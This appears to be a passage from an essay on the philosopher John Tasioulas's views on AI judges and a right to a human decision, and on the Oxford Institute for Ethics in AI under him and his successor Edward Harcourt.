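Tasioulas presented the paper in Sydney on 2 September 2025, according to the Australian Academy of Law's page *What's Wrong With AI Judges?* (2025). Kristina Stern, a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, replied. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas* (2025), she welcomed his analysis as confirming what many judges already felt about their work, then raised three difficulties.

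One is "technology creep". Tasioulas had deliberately discussed machines that replace judges, but Stern observed that courts are adopting machines that assist judges and can still shape the result. Brazil's VICTOR system helps filter which appeals reach the country's Supreme Federal Court. In the United States, COMPAS uses a 137-item questionnaire to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. China's Phoenix platform prepares draft judgments for judges to review and sign, reportedly in more than 15,000 cases. Courts can say that a human made each decision, but if nobody knows what standards the software applied, nobody can be sure that the court followed the announced law.

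This is probably her most important point, because it concerns courts as they are. Tasioulas had touched on it in the Elson Lecture, where he said that people tend to defer to automated advice, which blurs the line between assistance and delegation. In Leo's case, a judge who reads for a minute and then signs off on the tool's ten-month sentence is legally answerable for it, but has done little of the reasoning that makes answerability valuable.

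Stern next raised the difficulty of juries, which the public accepts even though they give no reasons and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions. She suggested that the main problem with AI judges may therefore be the lack of any human and moral framework, more than the lack of explanations. Tasioulas can partly accommodate this, since juries do well on reciprocity. But the example means that explainability is not essential to every legitimate court decision, and it puts more weight on reciprocity, the hardest value to measure.

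She also asked whether the comparison changes when governments have politicised the courts. A judge's written reasons may then conceal political loyalty, so a machine might look better. But she noted that a government or company could influence the machine's design, and that judges probably would not understand the technology well enough to notice. Her objection shows why the quality of actual judges matters more than Tasioulas allows when he appeals to hope.

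Senior judges have continued to look for a middle position. In a lecture published in August 2026, the speaker argued that lawyers and judges have "no choice" but to embrace AI to make their work faster and cheaper, and that the rule of law also requires them to resist some automation (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026). This position is compatible with Tasioulas's, though the lecture was not a reply to him.

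### What human rights can do for AI

The argument about judges rests on human dignity, and Tasioulas's theory of human rights rests partly on it too. He gives these rights an important but limited role in AI ethics. They bar sacrificing individuals for the general benefit, and they raise questions that a concern with fairness can miss. If a facial recognition system works badly on darker-skinned people, engineers can make it fairer by improving its accuracy for them. But Tasioulas noted in 2022 that privacy may still be a reason not to use it on anybody.

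Tasioulas is a pluralist, so he rejects human rights as the master concept for the whole subject. Ober and Tasioulas call approaches based on human rights law "incomplete" because these approaches leave out the virtues and the common good. A company could comply with every human rights treaty and still make products that leave its users lonelier or less capable. The law can also misstate a right, as Tasioulas thinks it does with the right to health.

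Kate Jones puts the opposite emphasis in the Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance*, arguing that governments and companies should start from existing human rights standards instead of inventing new ones. She says AI ethicists debate what fairness means while overlooking the years courts have spent interpreting it in real cases. Her advice is sound for a regulator who needs agreed rules soon, and Tasioulas could accept it as a starting point, but they differ more sharply where existing law gives little guidance.

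### A right to a human decision

The main example is a right to have a person make certain decisions. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Under the White House's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human, where appropriate. *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, a post on the Institute's website, describes a right to a human decision as going beyond the existing catalogue of human rights.

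In the Elson Lecture Tasioulas asked whether there is a moral case for such a right, whatever the law says. He identified three duties it might impose:

- to let people opt out of an automated decision;
- to let them appeal from a machine to a human;
- to keep machines from making the decision at all, even if the person affected would prefer one.

The right might cover decisions to kill, imprison, hire or dismiss someone, or to admit a student to university, but it would not cover traffic lights. Tasioulas declined to settle the list, saying that a philosopher has no special authority over it. As a test, he proposed that the case for the right is strongest where explanation, answerability and solidarity matter most, where a decision involves competing values on which reasonable people differ, and where it seriously affects someone's interests or rights. He added that people may also have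 a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for humans, even if each society may choose which ones.

His general theory allows for a new right of this kind because it ties human rights to the conditions of a historical period, and nobody needed a right to a human judge when every judge was human. But it also requires that the duties be feasible and that the interest be weighty enough to impose them on others, and the court backlogs make both conditions hard to meet. If an algorithm decides a case in a day and a human judge takes four years, an opt-out is of little use to anyone who cannot wait. An outright ban would stop a defendant who shares Dhami's preference from choosing the algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with an argument based on autonomy. Tasioulas's point about society as a whole might justify the ban, but then the right would protect a shared way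 of life as much as the individual defendant.

In a talk at the University of Oxford, the speaker tested three possible foundations for a right to a human judge: human dignity, the wish for a judge who can grasp and explain moral reasons, and democratic values. The speaker concluded that the right can be justified, but that the justification is surprisingly complicated and broader principles of justice may often achieve more. For Leo, a well-funded appeal court might matter more than a right to a human judge at the first hearing.

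### The AI2050 project

Tasioulas planned to develop these ideas with Hélène Landemore, a Yale political scientist who argues for giving ordinary citizens a larger part in government. AI2050, a programme of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures, founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funded their work. The University of Oxford's *Oxford philosopher launches project to explore the ethics of AI* (2023) announced in February that they would spend three years studying whether AI creates a need for new human rights, including a right to human decisions, and whether AI tools can make democracy more participatory. According to Schmidt Sciences, which now hosts the programme's pages, Tasioulas was to propose new rights, write guidelines for AI developers, and explore how AI-assisted public deliberation could support those rights.

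The programme's page lists only two results, few compared with that plan. Both are from 2023: a *Sunday Times* article with Nigel Shadbolt, "Time is running out: six ways to contain AI", and a "community perspective" featuring Tasioulas. Neither is joint work with Landemore. The list may be incomplete, since the page still describes Tasioulas as the Institute's director. His 2024 white paper with Ober discusses both the right to a human decision and AI in democracy, but its acknowledgements list other funders and do not mention AI2050.

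### The United Nations resolution of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights without a vote. Thirteen states co-sponsored it. Yuval Shany, a fellow of the Institute and former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, analysed the resolution in *Towards a global AI human rights law?* on the Institute's website. The Council had passed resolutions on new digital technologies since 2019, but Shany calls this the first detailed one devoted only to AI's effects on human rights.

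In its preamble, the Council lists AI's benefits for health, education and development, and its risks to privacy, free expression, equal treatment and decent work. It says human dignity and agency should remain central to AI, and asks for explainability, accountability, "meaningful human oversight" and effective remedies. In the operative paragraphs, it affirms that international law applies to AI from design to use, and calls on states to address harm to human rights. La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), a Swiss news report, adds that humans must control any decision in which AI plays a part, and that the UN human rights office must report within a year.

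Shany welcomes the resolution but had wanted something more ambitious and thinks it "falls short in several ways". In February 2026 the Institute launched his white paper, which proposes an international AI bill of human rights with seven rights, including a right of access to AI, according to the Institute's announcement, *Shaping the future of AI and human rights* (2026).

Much of the Council's language resembles Tasioulas's, especially on dignity, explanation and accountability. But the Council requires human oversight, which is weaker than requiring a human decision. A state could provide oversight by having an official supervise the tool used to sentence Leo, while a right to a human decision might require a judge to decide his sentence, or at least to hear his appeal. The Council's requirement also covers more decisions, including some that Tasioulas would probably consider too trivial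 for a right.

They also differ over the environment. The Council treats AI's environmental damage as a threat to the human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. Tasioulas gives such damage as an example of something that human rights only partly cover. If a data centre drains a village's river, the Council can recognise the harm to the village. On Tasioulas's view, the loss of the river's wildlife could be a further wrong, even if nobody lived there.

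## 2020 to 2026: what the Institute became, and the change of director

Tasioulas's first public event as director listed on OxTalks, the university's events calendar, was a webinar on AI and human rights on 1 December 2020. He appeared with Stephen Schwarzman, the Institute's donor, the vice-chancellor Louise Richardson and the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman. He then had a first team of seven, no permanent building, and academic posts still to fill.

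### Posts and students

By November 2022 the Institute had filled three of its five posts for professors and associate professors, Tasioulas said in the Blog of the APA's *Interview with John Tasioulas*. The Institute was advertising a fourth, for a moral philosopher, and he expected the fifth to go to someone in political science or law. Four postdoctoral fellows worked on subjects such as autonomous weapons and AI's effect on human autonomy.

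He cared that the professors' jobs did not depend on short-term grants, or "soft money", because this left them free to choose their own questions. He also wanted Oxford's other philosophers to accept them as equals, and not to treat AI ethics as "parallel play", the term for children playing side by side but not together.

His reasons went back to bioethics, which he had used as a cautionary tale in 2020. In the 2022 interview he said, crediting Julian Savulescu, that medical ethics becomes thin and bureaucratic, a matter of sitting on committees, when it loses contact with philosophy. AI ethics has a further difficulty, because AI affects medicine, law, war, the arts and much else, and nobody can be an expert on the ethics of them all. Tasioulas therefore wanted people to keep a base in an established discipline and learn particular areas of application well. That is good advice for a scholar,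 but an institute with five senior posts will still have large gaps in its expertise.

Young philosophers also needed to see that they could make a career in the subject. The Institute joined the Australian National University, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Toronto in the Philosophy, AI, and Society Network, led by the philosopher Seth Lazar. The network was preparing a colloquium in Oxford for doctoral students. Tasioulas and his colleague Linda Eggert were also planning an annual summer academy for senior decision-makers.

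The staff kept growing. In August 2026 the Institute's team page listed six professors, associate professors and lecturers, six postdoctoral fellows and eight doctoral scholars. Of the five academics in the 2020 team, only Carissa Véliz was still there. One of the professors, Ignacio Cofone, is a lawyer. Three of the doctoral scholars were in computer science, three in philosophy, one in law and one in population health. This was a real mix of disciplines, but none of the academics or scholars specialised in literature, history or music, which Tasioulas had also hoped to draw on.

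The Institute offered up to two new doctoral scholarships for the autumn of 2026. According to its *DPhil Scholarships* page, each covers tuition fees, whatever the student's fee status, and a living allowance for up to three years. Candidates may come from any discipline if they take "a humanities-based approach". The suggested topics include the right to a human decision, one of Tasioulas's main subjects.

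*Visiting Fellowship* (Watson, 2024) invited applications for three one-term visiting fellowships at the Institute in 2025–26. Fellows would receive up to nine weeks' free accommodation, an economy flight and £500 for networking. The Institute said it would generally prefer people who would struggle to come without its support, but the listed benefits do not include a salary, so the scheme mainly suits people whose employers keep paying them.

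### Workshops, colloquia and a day in Athens

Tasioulas hosted or co-hosted 40 events between October 2022 and February 2025, by a count of the OxTalks listings. Most were lunchtime research seminars. Ten were colloquia, at which speakers from different fields usually discussed a single question. At one in May 2023, two legal philosophers, a law commissioner and a researcher on access to justice discussed whether AI belongs in the law or will replace it.

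The day-long workshop on AI and judgement, on 12 January 2023, cast its net wider. The speakers were:

- the philosophers Onora O'Neill and Barry Smith;
- the historian of science Lorraine Daston;
- Fergus Gleeson, a radiologist;
- Lord Neuberger, a former president of the UK Supreme Court;
- Georgina Born, who studies music.

Gleeson and Neuberger came from medicine and law, the two fields Tasioulas had contrasted a year earlier. The workshop also followed his advice about expertise by bringing together people who each had first-hand experience of one kind of judgement.

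Josiah Ober gave the first annual lecture, on AI ethics and Aristotle, according to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, gave the lecture in October 2023, and the political philosopher Joshua Cohen spoke on fairness in June 2024.

Tasioulas also gave a platform to thinkers he had criticised. In May 2023 two of the Institute's philosophers gave a seminar called "Noise: A Flaw in Algorithmic Judgement?", a play on the title of a book Cass Sunstein co-wrote. Sunstein spoke in March 2024 about goods that people buy but wish did not exist. Stuart Russell spoke on "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" on 27 February 2025. OxTalks lists Tasioulas and the philosopher Ruth Chang as the hosts of Russell's talk.

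The most public of these events was the Lyceum Project, which Ober and Tasioulas held at the Athens Conservatory on 20 June 2024, the same week they issued their white paper on Aristotle. The speakers included Nelson, Yuval Shany, the computer scientist Costis Daskalakis and the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis. Tasioulas had promised in 2020 to take the subject beyond universities, and the event did so by involving a head of government. He had also promised argument among ordinary citizens, and an afternoon of invited speakers fell some way short of that.

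### Advising governments

Prime Minister Mitsotakis had already appointed Tasioulas to a new advisory committee on AI, as The Greek Herald reported in *Two Greek Australian professors named on Greece’s new AI Advisory Committee*. The committee first met in October 2023. According to Papadopoulos (2023), in *Greece tackles Artificial Intelligence with team of experts*, its members discussed better public services, faster justice, responses to natural disasters, and teaching children about AI. Tasioulas had written cautiously about AI adjudicative tools, for which faster justice is the strongest practical argument.

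The committee set out a national strategy in the Greek government's *Blueprint for Greece’s AI Transformation* (2024). The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* lists the strategy's six objectives. Most concern data, research, education and investment, but the last is to launch a global forum on AI ethics and an observatory on AI and democracy. That objective is the closest to Tasioulas's interests, but the strategy was the committee's work, and there is no good basis for crediting any one part of it to him.

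He also sat on the international advisory board of the European Parliament's science and technology panel, according to a biography the Institute published while he was director. A University of Oxford profile also lists him as a member of an AI consultative group of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements in how other agencies work.

### The Paris summit

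His publications show his views on policy more clearly. In February 2025 governments met in Paris for the third international AI summit, after Bletchley Park and Seoul. Fifty-seven states and international bodies signed its declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. In *The Paris AI Summit*, a post on the Institute's blog, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the meeting a missed opportunity. But they welcomed the declaration's attention to work, human rights and sustainability, which they preferred to the earlier summits' focus on safety and existential threats.

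Most of the post is a reply to the American vice-president, JD Vance, who had warned the summit against "excessive regulation". The three writers suggested that four ethical arguments in his speech arguably support some kinds of regulation, whether or not he intended it. Vance said that large companies ask for safety rules that keep out smaller rivals. The writers replied that, if so, governments should also use competition law against the large companies. He wanted AI to help workers and not replace them. They thought this would take strong unions and public incentives for the right kinds of technology. He also said AI should be free of ideological bias, and objected to foreign rules on American technology companies. But they argued that a government that puts America first must accept that other countries may put their own values first, including in their laws on speech.

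They were less sure about the fourth argument, on energy. AI uses a lot of power, but Vance had hinted that it might also help produce and store cleaner energy. They called the choice between limiting the harm now and betting on later gains "an open and difficult ethical question".

This argument is effective because it starts from what the opponent already accepts. The post's own proposal is less developed. It called for democratic allies to agree on "a shared regulatory vision" while each remained free to set its own rules on speech, but it did not specify which matters they should settle together. It also referred to AI's "supposed existential threat" without examining the evidence for it. Two weeks later Tasioulas co-hosted the colloquium with Russell, who has spent years arguing that the danger is real.

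### What his colleagues built

Caroline Green, the Institute's director of research, co-wrote the post on Paris, but much of her work was her own. In March 2025 an Oxford project on generative AI in social care held what the Institute describes as the first British summit on the subject. The minister for social care addressed the 150 attendees, who included care workers, people with experience of care, and researchers. Green then led a white paper that participants helped to write. The summit and white paper came closer than the Athens event to giving people affected by a technology a say in its use, which is one of the main demands of humanistic ethics.

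Green also leads the Accelerator Fellowship Programme, a five-year scheme to influence regulation, business practice and public understanding. The University of Oxford announced it on 3 March 2025 in *Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI launches Accelerator Fellowship Programme* (2025). The Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation helps fund it, and Nigel Shadbolt provides guidance. The first four fellows were Nelson, Sunstein, Shany and Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI. In May 2025 the programme held a workshop at Westminster on copyright and AI-generated work.

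Tasioulas, the Institute's first director, said in 2022 that Shadbolt had "played a key role" in founding it, and the Institute calls Shadbolt its "founding architect". Shadbolt later became its distinguished senior scientist, and he advises the British government on science policy.

The Institute's *AI Ethics at Oxford Blog* gives a rough idea of how widely its members shared the work of reaching the public. Tasioulas co-wrote four of the 20 posts dated between December 2023 and June 2025, and Shany wrote or co-wrote another four. Edward Harcourt, who later succeeded Tasioulas, contributed an essay in October 2024 on building AI "in the image of the human".

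### The end of the directorship

Tasioulas resigned as director in September 2025. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that the university had begun investigating harassment allegations against him five months before he resigned, according to the philosophy news site Daily Nous, in an account reposted by College Ethics. Daily Nous noted that the Bloomberg article gave neither the specific allegations nor any findings. Tasioulas denies the allegations and says he will take legal action, according to an update to Leiter Reports' *Sexual harassment at Oxford (a continuing saga, alas)*. Cherwell's *Bloomberg investigation sparks scrutiny over Oxford’s handling of sexual misconduct* (2025) reports that a university spokesperson said Oxford cannot comment on individual cases.

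### The Institute under Edward Harcourt

The university replaced Tasioulas with Edward Harcourt, a professor of philosophy at Oxford and a fellow of Keble College. Harcourt became interim director for a 12-month term, according to the Institute's *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director*. He was still interim director in March 2026, but by August the Institute's staff page listed him as director, as did *What AI is asking us about ourselves*, a University of Oxford profile from the middle of the year. The new title suggests a longer appointment, although neither page announces one.

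From 2018 to 2022 Harcourt was a director at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the British public research funder, where he helped to develop a national programme on responsible AI. He says his priority is to build the Institute's relationships with the rest of the university, with government and with private companies, while keeping its research independent. Tasioulas wanted much the same, but put academic rigour first and spoke more about citizens than about companies.

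Their philosophical interests overlap too. Harcourt works between ethics and the philosophy of mind, and asks what people can learn about themselves by thinking about machines. One question in his research area, described in the Institute's *AI and humanity*, is whether a machine can tell anybody anything. It plainly can if telling is only the transfer of information, but if telling is partly a relationship between people, like shaking hands, a chatbot's answer may be accurate and still lack something. This resembles Tasioulas's argument about AI judges.

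Tasioulas mostly blamed technology companies for giving AI ethics a bad name. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, accepts that people should challenge superficial ethical labels, but warns that people can also use criticism of AI to hide their own responsibility for the values and behaviour that AI systems embody. The warning is useful as long as it does not spread the blame too evenly, since the people who design and sell a chatbot have far more control over it than its users do.

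In 2025 the Institute moved into the Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, for which Schwarzman had by then increased his gifts to £185 million. The centre gives the Institute the public space, close to the arts, promised in the original plan. In *AI, the potter’s wheel and the human capacity for invention*, Harcourt invited the public to a free discussion there, on 25 April 2026, about whether there is such a thing as ethical AI. The Institute had also collaborated with the artist Es Devlin on a series of workshops.

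The Accelerator Fellowship Programme has grown fastest. Its *Meet Our Fellows* page listed eleven fellows in October 2026, in addition to the first four. They include Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, Marietje Schaake, who writes on technology companies' power over democracy, and Isabelle Ferreras, who studies work and corporate governance. Several are not academics, including a performance artist and a strategist for an American alliance of domestic workers. According to the programme's *Join us* page, applicants must show that their work will have a strong effect outside universities, and the work must fit the Institute's research priorities.

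Russell is now one of the senior fellows. Tasioulas had criticised Russell's view of morality but co-hosted his talk in Oxford seven months before resigning, so the appointment is not necessarily a break with Tasioulas.
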